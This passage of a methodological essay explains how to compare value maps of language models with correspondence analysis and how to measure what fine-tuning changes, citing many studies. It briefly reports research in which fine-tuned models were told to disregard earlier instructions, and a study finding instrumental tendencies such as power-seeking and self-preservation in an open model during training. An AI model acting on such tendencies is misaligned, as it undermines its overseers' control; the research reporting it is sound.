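The sums run over all models. Because the coordinates on an MCA axis average zero, φ equals the ordinary correlation when all models have the same weight. In the example, the first axes of the two maps have a congruence of 0, while the old first axis and the new second axis have a congruence of 1. Each axis of one map therefore has to be compared with every axis of the other. The coefficient also ignores the overall scale of the coordinates. *Coefficient of factor congruence (phi)*, a documentation page for an R function, notes that it equals 1 for loadings that differ only by a constant factor. A congruence of 1 therefore doesn't show that the A-B axis has lost a quarter of its variance.

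The RV coefficient compares whole configurations. For each pair of models, multiply their coordinates on each axis and add up the products. Call the result s on one map and t on the other. Then

RV = sum of st / √(sum of s² × sum of t²)

where the sums run over all pairs, including each model paired with itself. The coefficient ranges from 0 to 1. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly enlarging a map does not change it, and the two maps can have different numbers of axes. For the first two axes of the example, RV is 0.94. But large axes dominate it. If two maps share a first axis with an eigenvalue of 0.4 and have completely unrelated second axes with eigenvalues of 0.1, RV is also 0.94.

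RV can also be high by chance. Abdi gives its average over all random reorderings of the models in one map as √(β × β′)/(n − 1), where n is the number of models, and β and β′ are each map's squared sum of eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. This average is at most 0.05 for two-axis maps of 40 models, but about 0.8 for all 39 axes of two unrelated tables, each with 60 four-option questions. RV should therefore include only the axes that the researcher interprets, and a permutation test should accompany it. Abdi shows such a test for the congruence coefficient, using two experts' ratings of six wines on three scales. Their congruence was 0.74, and 2.6% of 10,000 random reorderings of the wines gave a larger value.

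Procrustes analysis fits one map onto the other. It centres both maps, scales each so that its squared coordinates add up to 1, and then rotates, reflects and rescales the second to bring each model as close as possible to its position on the first. The remaining sum of squared distances is

m² = 1 − (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)²

where the σ are the singular values of the matrix XᵀY, and X and Y hold the scaled coordinates of the models. Zero means a perfect fit. The two-axis maps in the example have an m² of 0.03. In the case of the unrelated second axes, m² is 0.36, so Procrustes analysis detects a problem that RV almost hides. However, the rotation undoes any swap of axes, and a small m² therefore doesn't mean that the same opposition comes first. Nor does a single total show which models moved, so it helps to list the remaining distance for each model.

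### Why axes swap and rotate

Suppose the paraphrase of C is imperfect, and model 6 answers no to it while model 8 answers yes. C and the paraphrase then have a correlation of 0.5, the same as A and B, and neither is correlated with A or B. The A-B axis and the C axis both have an eigenvalue of 0.375. Any two perpendicular lines in their plane capture the same variance, so the software may return these two axes or two diagonal mixtures of them. Naming one of those mixtures "tradition" would give meaning to a direction that resulted from rounding.

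Exact ties are unusual, but eigenvalues that are merely close cause nearly the same trouble. If a small change in the table introduces a covariance of e between two axes that were uncorrelated, and leaves their variances λ₁ and λ₂ alone, the axes turn by an angle θ, where

tan 2θ = 2e/(λ₁ − λ₂)

When e is 0.005, the axes turn by 22.5 degrees if the eigenvalues are 0.12 and 0.11, but by less than 6 degrees if they are 0.16 and 0.11. In the first case, the congruence of each axis with its old version drops to 0.92, although the two axes still span the same plane.

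Researchers should therefore compare planes as well as single axes. One way is to scale every axis to a variance of 1 and then compute RV, which equals 1 if the two planes coincide, however the axes lie within them. The example with the exact paraphrase gives an RV of 1. It makes sense to stop adding axes at a clear gap between eigenvalues. If axes 2 and 3 have nearly equal eigenvalues, the plane of axes 1 and 2 is unstable, and the three axes should be compared as one space.

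### From dropping one question to changing the questionnaire

The easiest test is to drop one question at a time and repeat the analysis. It needs no new answers, and 60 questions take 60 quick computations. In the enlarged example, dropping the paraphrase puts the A-B axis back in first place, which shows that the order of the axes depended on that one question. But with three copies of C, dropping one leaves two, and the C axis still comes first.

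Greenacre's four statements about science are a real example of this test. Three are critical of science, while the fourth, D, is favourable and predicts that science will fix environmental problems without people having to live very differently. On the first axis, the squared correlation with the total score is between 0.51 and 0.63 for each critical statement, but 0.11 for D. Dropping D raises the first eigenvalue from 0.457 to 0.602. Part of this increase is automatic, because dropping a question raises 1/Q from 0.25 to 0.33, but the average covariance between different questions also rises, from 0.28 to 0.40.

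Greenacre therefore recommends removing D, and supports this with Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how consistently a set of questions measures one thing. For an MCA axis it is

α = Q/(Q − 1) × (1 − 1/(Qλ))

Alpha rises from 0.605 to 0.669 without D. For language models, deleting D for this reason could backfire, because it is the only statement worded in favour of science. Without it, agreement bias and distrust of science would produce the same answers. Repeating a question can also raise alpha. In the eight-model example, adding the paraphrase raises alpha from 0 to 0.67 on the C axis but lowers it from 0.50 to 0.44 on the A-B axis. A question that fits badly is worth checking, but poor fit alone is a weak reason to delete it.

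Removing a whole theme at a time tests whether the result depends on a group of similar questions. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on this in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*. They gave nine open-weight models 160 questions from the World Values Survey, covering 11 themes. They told the models to answer as members of particular social groups in 59 countries, and measured how closely the answers matched those of real people. They then removed each theme in turn and ranked the countries again by accuracy. The average correlation with the original ranking was between 0.939 and 0.983, depending on the model.

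This is reassuring about the ranking of countries, but it doesn't test a map of models. Each new ranking also shares ten of its 11 themes with the old one, so a high correlation is to be expected. An average over themes is probably more stable than an axis, which depends on the relationships between questions. When Jian and colleagues gave equal weight to questions instead of themes, the order of the nine models by average accuracy barely changed (rank correlation 0.933), but their order by how evenly that accuracy was spread over countries changed much more (0.567). Because the same change of weights can affect some results much more than others, the map's stability has to be tested on the map itself.

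Resampling questions within themes shows how much the result depends on the particular questions that represent each theme. The usual bootstrap draws questions with replacement, but it is a poor choice here because it puts exact copies of some questions into the table, and copies create axes. Drawing a random two-thirds of each theme's questions without replacement avoids this. After 500 draws, the researcher can fit every map onto the original with Procrustes analysis and plot each model as a cloud of 500 points. If the clouds of two models overlap heavily, the questionnaire cannot reliably separate them along these axes. (Variation between runs adds to this uncertainty and needs its own test.)

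These subsets still share most of their questions. Splitting the questionnaire into halves is stricter, because the two maps have no questions in common. Each half should contain half of the questions on each theme, and near-duplicates should stay together, since putting a question in one half and its paraphrase in the other would guarantee some agreement. Maps based on half the questions are noisier than the full map. If the models' positions on an axis correlate at r between the halves, the Spearman–Brown formula from test theory estimates the reliability of the full questionnaire as 2r/(1 + r), so a correlation of 0.7 becomes 0.82. A single split can show high agreement by chance, so it is better to average over a hundred or so splits.

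The most demanding test is to repeat the study with a questionnaire that other people wrote, because both halves of one questionnaire share its writers' idea of which themes matter and how to phrase them. Jian and colleagues repeated their main analysis with questions from another survey programme, the International Social Survey Programme, and found the same main pattern of inequality between countries. The closest evidence for models' own answers comes from the data of Sakhawat and colleagues, where economic scores on two political questionnaires correlate at about 0.7, but this compares single scores, not maps. A second questionnaire should use the same answer format as the first, because direct questions and scenarios can give unrelated results even on the same value.

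If only one of these tests is feasible, repeated half-splits seem the best choice, because they need no new data and the two halves of each split share no questions.

### Balancing the themes

The simplest remedy is to keep near-duplicates from entering the table as separate questions. Averaging the answers to C and its exact paraphrase into one question restores the original three-question table. Paraphrases therefore belong among a question's 20 runs, as recommended earlier.

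Giving every theme equal weight corrects for differences in the number of questions per theme. The number of questions is a poor guide to a theme's weight, because questions with more options count for more. Of the 160 questions of Jian and colleagues, 42 concern social values and norms and have 3.2 options on average, while 12 concern ethics and have ten options each. If every option were chosen by at least one model, the 12 ethical questions would account for about 18% of the total variance in an MCA and the 42 social ones for about 15%. A researcher can equalize the weights by multiplying all the columns of each theme by its own constant before the decomposition, so that every theme has the same total variance.

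Published tests also use weights, which users seldom see. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the scoring of the Political Compass by submitting 372 random sets of answers to its website and fitting a linear model to the scores. On 50 held-out sets, the model's typical error was about 0.003 points on a scale from −10 to 10. They found that 18 statements affect the economic score and 43 affect the social score. One statement, about restricting monopolies, affects neither, which they confirmed by changing its answer on the website.

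Moving from one extreme answer to the other changes the economic score by an average of 1.11 points per economic statement, but the social score by only 0.47 points per social statement. This is apparently because the 18 economic statements have to cover the same 20 points as the 43 social ones. The two themes therefore get equal weight, but each economic answer matters more. As a result, Debevc and colleagues calculate that, for random answers, the standard deviation of the economic score is 1.6 times that of the social score. An MCA of the same statements would instead give more weight to the social theme. With four categories in use for every statement, the social statements would account for 69% of the total variance and the economic ones for 29%. Neither set of weights is neutral, and an important theme needs enough questions from the start.

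Equal weights don't solve the problem in the enlarged example. If A and B form one theme and C and its paraphrase another, each theme already has half of the total variance. The C axis still comes first because all of the C theme's variance lies in one direction, while the A-B theme's variance is spread over two.

Multiple factor analysis, which Brigitte Escofier and Jérôme Pagès developed in the 1980s, corrects for this. It first runs a separate MCA on each theme and then divides the theme's weight by its first eigenvalue. No theme can then contribute more than 1 to any axis. Alone, the A-B theme has eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25, and the C theme has 1 and 0. After the division, the combined analysis has these axes:

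| Axis | Equal themes | Multiple factor analysis |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.500 | 1 |
| A and B together | 0.375 | 1 |
| A against B | 0.125 | 0.333 |

The two main axes are now tied, which fits two unrelated themes with one strong opposition each. With real data, the first eigenvalue is near 1 if the themes have nothing in common and equals the number of themes if they all share the same main axis. The method also places each model once per theme, so a reader can see whether a model that looks moderate overall is traditional on family and permissive on punishment.

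Multiple factor analysis amplifies themes whose questions are unrelated. With 40 models, ten unrelated yes-or-no questions would have a first eigenvalue of about 0.2 by chance, and dividing by it would give this noise as much influence on an axis as a real opposition. A shuffling test for each theme can identify such cases. The results also depend on how the researcher divides the questions into themes. Splitting "family" into "marriage" and "children", for example, would roughly double its influence. It seems best to publish the ordinary MCA beside the balanced analysis and to trust the axes that appear in both.

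### What the wording alone predicts

Even a balanced questionnaire has a structure before anyone answers it, because some questions resemble each other. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, measured how much of the structure of human values this resemblance can reproduce. They used the 57 statements of a revised Schwartz questionnaire, which covers 19 narrower values with three statements each. They computed an embedding for each statement, which is a list of numbers representing its text, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings.

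Raw embeddings make almost all statements look alike because the statements share the same style and grammar. As a result, opposed values, such as conformity and self-direction, don't correlate negatively as they should. Pellert and colleagues subtracted the average of all 57 embeddings from each one, a step they call SQuID, and negative correlations appeared. They then compared the 171 similarities between pairs of values with those in pooled human data from 49 countries. The correlation was 0.74, so the wording explained 55% of the variance in the human similarities.

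They also drew a two-dimensional map of the 19 values from each source and fitted one onto the other with Procrustes analysis. The congruence coefficients were 0.88 for the first dimension and 0.82 for the second. A common rule of thumb treats coefficients from 0.85 to 0.94 as fair similarity, so the second dimension falls slightly short. These results come from the best of five embedding models. The questionnaire and the theory behind it are public, so the embedding model may have learned part of the structure from texts about Schwartz's work. The comparison uses averages of three statements, and single questions would probably agree less well.

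Still, a map of language models could reproduce Schwartz's arrangement of values mainly because the models give similar answers to similarly worded questions. A researcher can check this by comparing two tables. The first records how dissimilar the embeddings of each pair of questions are, after subtracting the average embedding. The second records how weakly the models' answers to each pair are associated. The Mantel coefficient, which Abdi describes alongside RV, is the correlation between the corresponding off-diagonal entries of the two tables. Shuffling the questions in one table shows how large a correlation chance can produce.

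The axes could still be meaningful if the correlation were high. Two questions about equality are worded alike because they share a subject, and a model with a consistent view should answer them alike. Wording also can only predict which questions go together, not where a particular model lies. The most interesting links are those that wording does not predict. If models that object to eating meat also tend to oppose long prison sentences, similar wording is unlikely to be the reason, and the axis that joins the two themes probably describes something about the models.

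## Measuring what fine-tuning changes

The tests so far keep the models fixed and vary the questions. To measure what fine-tuning changes, a researcher instead asks the same questions before and after it. A model may move along an existing axis of the map, for instance towards the secular end. If a researcher fine-tunes many models, the axes themselves may also change, because answers that used to go together no longer do. These two kinds of change require different analyses.

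### Movement on a fixed map

To measure movement, the researcher computes the axes from the original models and adds the fine-tuned model as a supplementary point. If the fine-tuned model were active, it would pull the axes towards itself, and some of its movement would disappear. The transition formula gives its new position, and subtracting the old one gives the movement along an axis:

movement = 1/(Q√λ) × the sum of (p′ − p) × y over all categories

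Here p is the share of runs in which the model gave a particular answer before training, p′ is the share after training, and y is that answer's coordinate on the axis.

In the eight-model example, model 6 answered yes only to C. Suppose a developer retrains it and it now answers yes to A as well. On axis 1, "yes" to A lies at 0.866 and "no" at −0.866, so the model moves by (0.866 + 0.866)/(3 × 0.707), or 0.816.

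| Model 6 | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −0.816 | 0.577 | 0 |
| After | 0 | 0.577 | 0.816 |
| Movement | 0.816 | 0 | 0.816 |

The usual two-axis map shows model 6 moving from one side to the middle along axis 1 and not moving along axis 2. It doesn't show that the model moved just as far along axis 3. Relative to the spread of the eight models on each axis, the movement along axis 3 is larger, at 2.0 standard deviations compared with 1.2 along axis 1.

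To find out how much a map leaves out, one can apply the earlier formula for squared distances to the model's old and new answers:

D² = (1/Q) × the sum of (p′ − p)²/f over all categories

For model 6, the squared distance is (2 + 2)/3, or 1.33. Movement along the first two axes accounts for 0.67, so half of it lies outside the map. It makes sense to publish this remainder next to every arrow on a map of fine-tuned models.

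The problem is worse when there are fewer models than categories. In the earlier table of 40 models and 60 questions, the map has only 39 axes, but a fine-tuned model can also move in the other 141 of the 180 directions that the answers allow. In the extreme case, all 40 models disagree with a statement. The table then has no column for "agree", so a fine-tuned model that starts to agree doesn't move at all. The formula for D² also fails, because f is zero for the new answer. The map therefore needs an accompanying list of the questions on which the answers changed most, including the unanimous ones.

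Using one of the active models as the "before" point also introduces a bias. The axes partly fit the random variation in the active models' answers, which pushes their points outwards. If the same model answers the whole questionnaire again, its new point will on average lie slightly closer to the centre, even without any training. Collecting a fresh set of runs from the original model and placing them on the map as a supplementary point too corrects this.

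### When the dimensions themselves change

Suppose retraining makes each of the eight models answer B as it used to answer C, and C as it used to answer B. On the old map, the average position stays at the centre and the variance along axis 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.333. The models' total variance is still 1, so this fall doesn't mean that training made them more alike.

A separate MCA of the new answers gives the same eigenvalues as before, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, but axis 1 now joins A with C instead of B. The congruence between the new and old first axes, calculated from the category coordinates, is only 0.5.

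The categories matter here because every model has exactly the same position on the new map as on the old one. Comparing only the models' coordinates would give a congruence of 1, and Procrustes analysis would find a perfect fit. Maps based on different questionnaires have different categories, so only the models' coordinates can be compared. After fine-tuning, the questions are the same, so the researcher can compare both the coordinates of the models and those of the categories.

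Random variation between runs also lowers the congruence. To measure this effect, a researcher can split the original models' 20 runs into two sets of ten, analyse each set and compare the axes. If the congruence between ten runs before training and ten runs after it is clearly lower than the congruence between these two sets, the dimensions have probably changed. Alternatively, multiple factor analysis can treat the "before" and "after" tables as two themes and place each model twice on common axes.

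One fine-tuned model is enough to start studying how models move within a value space, but studying whether the dimensions themselves change takes dozens. This is probably why, as of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a comparison for value questions. Research on the internal activations of single models provides some indirect evidence. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an internal structure matching human moral categories arises in pretraining and that later training selectively alters it. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured how similar 66 values from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude are to one another inside other companies' models. Across eight combinations of base model and training method, the resulting tables of similarities correlated at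 0.84 on average. Relationships between values within a model therefore seem fairly robust. However, the axes of a value space describe differences between models, so the axes could change even if every model kept its internal structure.

### Separating the training data from everything else

To find out how a data set changes a model's values, researchers should fine-tune the same starting model on several data sets. Base models, which have only gone through pretraining, are a natural starting point but answer questionnaires poorly. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions in every set, so the team did not interpret these answers as values.

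If a researcher shuffles the options, a model like this divides its answers evenly and looks moderate. Almost any training will then seem to make it more opinionated. Something similar may have happened in an earlier comparison, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025). Political tests placed base models closer to the centre than conversational ones, although the base models' writing leaned mildly left. Rozado suggests that incoherent answers to the tests could explain the discrepancy.

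Liu, Bhatia and colleagues first taught four base models to follow instructions, using 19,748 ordinary examples from which they had removed everything relevant to the 66 values. This produced starting models that can answer questions but have had little training on values since pretraining.

The researcher also needs a control, a copy of the starting model that gets the same amount of training on neutral data. Suppose training on religious texts moves a model by 0.30 along an axis, and training on neutral texts moves it by 0.20 in the same direction. The religious content then accounts for only 0.10. When there are several axes, the researcher subtracts the control's movement from the other model's on each one. The subtraction cancels out the starting point and any error in measuring it.

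Two experiments show that results can mislead without a control. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning, left-leaning or balanced answers. Even the balanced version ended up to the right of the original model. Without that version, readers would have attributed the right-leaning version's whole shift to the slant of its answers. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to prefer either "coastal" or "southern" teams. The hypothesis was that these versions would become more liberal and more conservative, respectively. Instead, they gave similar answers to most of the nine political questions, and these answers were occasionally radical but had no clear lean either way. Comparing two trained versions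 with each other is therefore more informative than comparing either one with the original.

Neutral data are hard to find because a model's values can influence its answers even to unrelated questions. Liu, Xu and colleagues trained pairs of "teacher" models to favour opposite social groups, for example Democrats and Republicans. They then fine-tuned smaller "student" models on the teachers' answers to maths, general knowledge and language puzzles. The paired teachers were 62.8 points apart on a scale of agreement with the two groups, and their students were 1.5 to 5.6 points apart on average, depending on the student model. The students' gaps were small but went in the expected direction for every student model and every set of tasks. It therefore seems safest to take control data from a source unconnected to the values under study, and not from another model.

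### How many seeds and runs

Fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which a number called the seed fixes. Twenty runs of the questionnaire show how precisely we know one fine-tuned model's answers, but a second training on the same data might produce a different model. We can only find out by repeating the training with different seeds.

Liu, Xu and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with three seeds. They measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, and the standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and training method. In the least stable case, two models that differed only in their seed would typically be about 0.11 apart, which is at least as large as many real effects of training data.

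Random variation in a model's answers can also reverse the measured effect of fine-tuning. *Population Fidelity* (2026) measured three times how fine-tuning on German or Mexican data changed the way models represent those populations. The change had the same sign all three times in 23 of 24 comparisons for Germany, but in only 18 of 24 for Mexico. The models' weights were identical each time, so the reversals came from sampling alone.

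A sensible design would fine-tune one starting model on two contrasting data sets and one neutral data set, using the same five seeds for each. The 15 resulting models all answer the same 20 versions of every question, and the researcher places them on the fixed map. From the position of each model trained on contrasting data, the researcher subtracts the position of the neutral-data model with the same seed. This gives five displacement vectors for each contrasting data set. Their average is the estimated effect, and a confidence ellipse around it shows the uncertainty.

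For k seeds, and assuming roughly normal variation, a 95% ellipse extends in every direction by

√[2(k − 1)F/(k(k − 2))]

standard deviations of the displacements, where F is the 95% point of the F distribution with 2 and k − 2 degrees of freedom. This is about 16 standard deviations for three seeds, 2.3 for five and 1.0 for ten. An ellipse from three seeds is therefore practically useless. Researchers who can afford only three should choose a single axis in advance, because the interval along one axis extends only 2.5 standard deviations either way. Movement counts as an effect of the data only if the ellipse or interval excludes zero.

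Any random step in the analysis also needs a fixed seed. MCA has no random element, but shuffling tests and resampling do. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) followed a small model through 37 checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. An early version of that paper's analysis showed spikes at every checkpoint whose number was a multiple of 5,000. They came from running the analysis in batches without a fixed seed, and they disappeared once the seed was fixed.

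### What controlled experiments have found

Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then use preference training, which relies on people or other models to rate answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four Llama and Qwen base models through both stages. At each checkpoint they asked the model 550 open questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

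The choice of data for supervised fine-tuning had a strong and rapid effect on the model's answers. After the smallest Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 0.38. The share was close to its peak within the first 9% of the training steps. Training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, raised the neutral share by only 0.01 and the supportive share by 0.15. These changes match the data, as 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. On a value map, the WildChat model would probably move towards the "neither" answers, so it may have learned a habit of answering neutrally more than an opinion on immigration.

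Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training with popular data sets changes values very little, though their figures seem less clear-cut. One method, SimPO, raised the supportive share by 0.18 on immigration and by 0.27 on climate change, which is more than the effect of Alpaca on immigration. They attribute the generally small effects to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually express similar values. When they wrote new pairs of answers that took opposite sides, direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains directly on pairs of answers, raised the supportive share on immigration by 0.53. An older method, PPO, still changed almost nothing, probably because it penalises a model for departing from its starting point.

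Liu, Xu and colleagues controlled the data most tightly. They took survey questions on which the majorities of two American groups disagree, such as 200 that divide Democrats from Republicans, and built 11 data sets in which the share of one group's answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They trained three base models on these data in five ways, using supervised fine-tuning alone or followed by DPO, GRPO (a reinforcement learning method), or both in either order.

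The models exaggerated the imbalance in the training data. After supervised fine-tuning, a Llama model's agreement score with Democrats was 0.72 when 60% of the training answers were Democratic and 0.26 when 40% were. The standard deviation between seeds was about 0.04 for this model and method, so the exaggeration is unlikely to be due to chance. On questions that the training data did not cover, the models shifted less, but in the same direction.

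These movements may not be changes in values, though. When the team reversed the order of the options in the test, the effect of the training data usually reversed too, so a model trained mostly on Democratic answers tended to choose Republican ones. The models had apparently learned to choose certain option numbers along with, or instead of, certain opinions. Much of this movement would cancel out on a map based on shuffled options. Researchers who want to change a model's values should also shuffle the options in the training data.

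The same experiments suggest that we can't tell from a model's position how easily it will move. Some models reached a balanced score through balanced training alone, while others reached it by first learning to favour one party and then unlearning it. The team told both kinds to disregard earlier instructions and choose the other group's answer. Among models with two stages of training, those with a balanced history switched answers on 58% of the relevant questions, while those that had first favoured one party switched on only 5% to 7%. The two kinds could share one point on a value map, but a researcher could distinguish them by adding runs with such an instruction as supplementary points.

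### Effects on topics outside the training data

The economics experiment is the clearest case of a narrow data set shifting a model's answers on many topics. A judge model scored answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Across ten topics, such as criminal justice and the environment, the right-leaning version of GPT-4.1 moved 0.19 to the right and the left-leaning version moved 0.17 to the left. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, hardly changed. On an external set of opinion questions, the shifts were in the same directions but only 0.04 and 0.02, though the scales differ, so these numbers can't be compared directly with the judge's scores. A judge's scores for free text may also reflect tone as well as opinion. When Graham and colleagues trained models on food-safety advice, the scores for control questions moved by 0.27 to 0.59 on a scale from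 scientific to credulous.

Mixing in an equal amount of general data only partly reduced the spread to other topics. The left-leaning version still shifted significantly on all ten topics, and the right-leaning one on two. Anyone who fine-tunes a model on one theme should therefore test it on all themes of the questionnaire.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues tested whether they could predict which other values change when a model is trained on one. For 49 of their 66 values, they collected 4,000 pairs of answers in which one answer fitted the value better, and used DPO to train a separate copy of each model on each value. They then tested all 66 values in 11,188 dilemmas. The similarity between two values' descriptions hardly predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the models' internal activations while they applied the values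 predicted this much better, with a correlation of 0.45. Pellert and colleagues, by contrast, found that the wording of questionnaire statements predicted quite well which values go together in people. The two studies used different values and measures, but it seems risky to assume that a questionnaire's wording predicts which values will change together when a model is fine-tuned.

### Saved checkpoints and commercial releases

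Some developers publish checkpoints from each stage of training. These are useful to compare because they share the same pretraining, but each stage changes both the data and the training method, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared four checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They collected 2,160 answers to each of 239 political statements from European voting advice tools. On eight policy issues, the base model already leaned in the same direction as the later versions, and further training mainly changed the strength of its positions. The correlations between the checkpoints' positions and those in the training data ranged from 0.91 to 0.96, but each rests on only eight issues and doesn't show that the data caused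 the positions.

Fine-tuning can change the spread between personas much more than it changes a model's own position. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) asked models to answer World Values Survey questions as particular respondents from 12 countries. The Llama 3.1 70B base model's answers had 1.22 times the standard deviation of the real respondents' answers. The ratio fell to 0.59 after supervised fine-tuning, and was 0.64 and then 0.60 after two further stages. On a value map with personas as supplementary points, the cloud of personas would probably shrink to about half its width. Part of the lost spread may have been noise, since the base model made larger errors than the later versions. The base model also needed a different prompt format, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole change.

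Comparing only the first and last checkpoints can miss changes that later reverse. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tested OLMo 3 for instrumental convergence, the tendency to seek things such as power or self-preservation because they help with almost any goal. The model showed this tendency in 25% of 76 tasks after supervised fine-tuning and in 38% after DPO. During reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the figure rose to 46%, then fell to about 12% by the end. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) studied behaviours that Tulu 3, another series of open models, had learned in supervised fine-tuning. It found no clear pattern in how later stages strengthened or weakened them, although they generally did not disappear. Plotting every available checkpoint as a supplementary point would help show these intermediate changes.

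We can learn even less about fine-tuning by comparing commercial releases. Two models from one company may differ in their pretraining data, size, fine-tuning and default instructions, and the company rarely publishes all of these. We can't tell, for example, which of these differences separates the two DeepSeek models on The Economist's map. Similarities are just as hard to explain. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) found the same cultural profile in Claude Sonnet 4 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but the cause could be the constitution, shared training data or both.

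## How the method differs from factor analysis and related techniques

Plisiecki and colleagues found their dominant dimension with principal component analysis (PCA), and psychologists who develop questionnaires usually prefer factor analysis. MCA would often find the same dimensions in the same answers, because the three methods share much of their mathematics, but they make different assumptions about where the answers come from.

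### Summaries and causes

PCA and MCA summarise a table, but they don't explain why some answers go together. Factor analysis does. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, write the answer to a question as

x = α + λξ + ε

Here ξ is the respondent's position on an unobserved trait, the factor. The loading λ measures how strongly the answer depends on that trait, α is a constant, and ε is error specific to this question. Factor analysis normally assumes that the errors of different questions are uncorrelated, so any correlation between answers must come from the factor. If the answers and the factor all have a variance of 1, λ² is the share of a question's variance that comes from the factor, and the correlation between two questions is the product of their loadings.

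A value map doesn't need such a strong claim, because values here are regularities in the answers, whatever produces them. Answers to two questions about prisons may be associated because models have something like an attitude to punishment, or because several developers used the same example answers about crime. MCA would return the same axis in both cases. A factor model could also fit equally well in both, but calling ξ an "attitude to punishment" would be misleading in the second. The advantage of the stronger claim is that it can be used to make predictions, since answers to new questions about punishment should also depend on the attitude if it exists.

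### The eight models again

*Analysis of a Binary Table*, a page from an online textbook, notes that for yes-or-no questions, PCA with one column per question gives the same result as MCA of the full table, apart from scaling. PCA of the standardised answers gives the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, so in the eight-model example each MCA eigenvalue is the corresponding PCA eigenvalue divided by Q.

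PCA and MCA both look for the axis with the highest squared correlations with the questions. PCA adds these squared correlations, while MCA averages them, as Greenacre shows. On axis 1 they are 0.75 for A, 0.75 for B and 0 for C, so the sum is 1.5 and the average is 0.5. A and B each have a component loading of 0.866, the square root of 0.75. This is also the coordinate of "yes" to A on the MCA map, because the models split evenly on A.

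Factor analysis gives a lower loading because it treats part of each answer as error. A and B have a correlation of 0.5, so their loadings must multiply to 0.5. Two loadings of 0.707 satisfy this, but so do 1 and 0.5, or 0.9 and 0.56. To identify a factor from only two questions, the researcher therefore has to add an assumption, such as equal loadings. A third question would help only if it were correlated with both, and C is correlated with neither. For the same reason, factor analysis has no common factor for C, whereas MCA gives it the whole of axis 2.

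The gap between factor loadings and component loadings shrinks as questions are added. If all questions correlate at 0.5 with one another, the factor loading is 0.707 for any number of questions, while the component loading falls from 0.866 with two questions to 0.742 with ten and 0.713 with 60.

A yes-or-no answer may also hide finer differences. The tetrachoric correlation assumes that a continuous, normally distributed trait lies behind each answer, and that respondents say yes when the trait is above some threshold. It then estimates the correlation between the two traits. When both questions split the respondents evenly, the formula is

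tetrachoric correlation = sin(2π(p − 1/4))

where p is the share of respondents who say yes to both. Three of the eight models say yes to both A and B, so p is 0.375 and the correlation is sin(π/4), or 0.707. The observed correlation is only 0.5 because a yes-or-no answer discards information about the trait.

| Correlation between A and B | Component loading | Factor loading, assuming equal loadings |
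|---|---|---|
| Observed: 0.5 | 0.866 | 0.707 |
| Tetrachoric: 0.707 | 0.924 | 0.841 |

With eight models, the tetrachoric correlation is far too imprecise to use. If both questions split the models evenly, its only possible values are 0, ±0.707 and ±1. It is also less necessary with a fuzzy-coded table, which already distinguishes a model that says yes in 11 of 20 runs from one that says yes in all 20.

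### Rotation and fit

Suppose two questions are about family and two are about punishment. Questions on the same theme have a correlation of 0.6, and questions on different themes have a correlation of 0.2. In an unrotated PCA, all four questions load 0.71 on the first axis. On the second axis, the family questions load 0.55 and the punishment questions load −0.55. A reader would conclude that models differ mainly in a general outlook, and then in how they treat family compared with punishment.

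Varimax, the most common rotation, turns the axes so that each question loads highly on as few of them as possible. Here it turns them by 45 degrees. The family questions then load 0.89 on one axis and 0.11 on the other, and the punishment questions do the reverse. The same plane now seems to show two separate attitudes. In factor analysis, both versions fit the data equally well, so the choice between them is a matter of interpretation. A finding that models differ along "one general dimension" may therefore depend partly on the decision not to rotate.

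MCA users rarely rotate their axes. The sociologist Will Atkinson reports in *Charting fields and spaces quantitatively* that many in the French tradition regard rotation as an artificial distortion, but he warns that an unrotated axis can give a skewed picture of the opposition a researcher wants to study. It seems sensible to publish the unrotated map and to mention any rotation that makes the plane easier to interpret.

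Unlike MCA, a factor model can be wrong, because it restricts the pattern of correlations. If a single factor explained the four questions, multiplying the correlation within the family theme by the correlation within the punishment theme would give the same result as multiplying two correlations between the themes, because each product contains all four loadings once. But the correlations are 0.6 within each theme and 0.2 between themes, so the products are 0.36 and 0.04, and one factor is not enough. Researchers usually summarise such mismatches with fit indices such as the RMSEA and the CFI.

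This is an advantage of factor analysis, but the technique is hard to use with few models. Sixty questions have 1,770 pairwise correlations, and 40 models are too few to estimate them all reliably. The standard maximum-likelihood method can't run at all when there are more questions than models, because the correlation matrix has no inverse.

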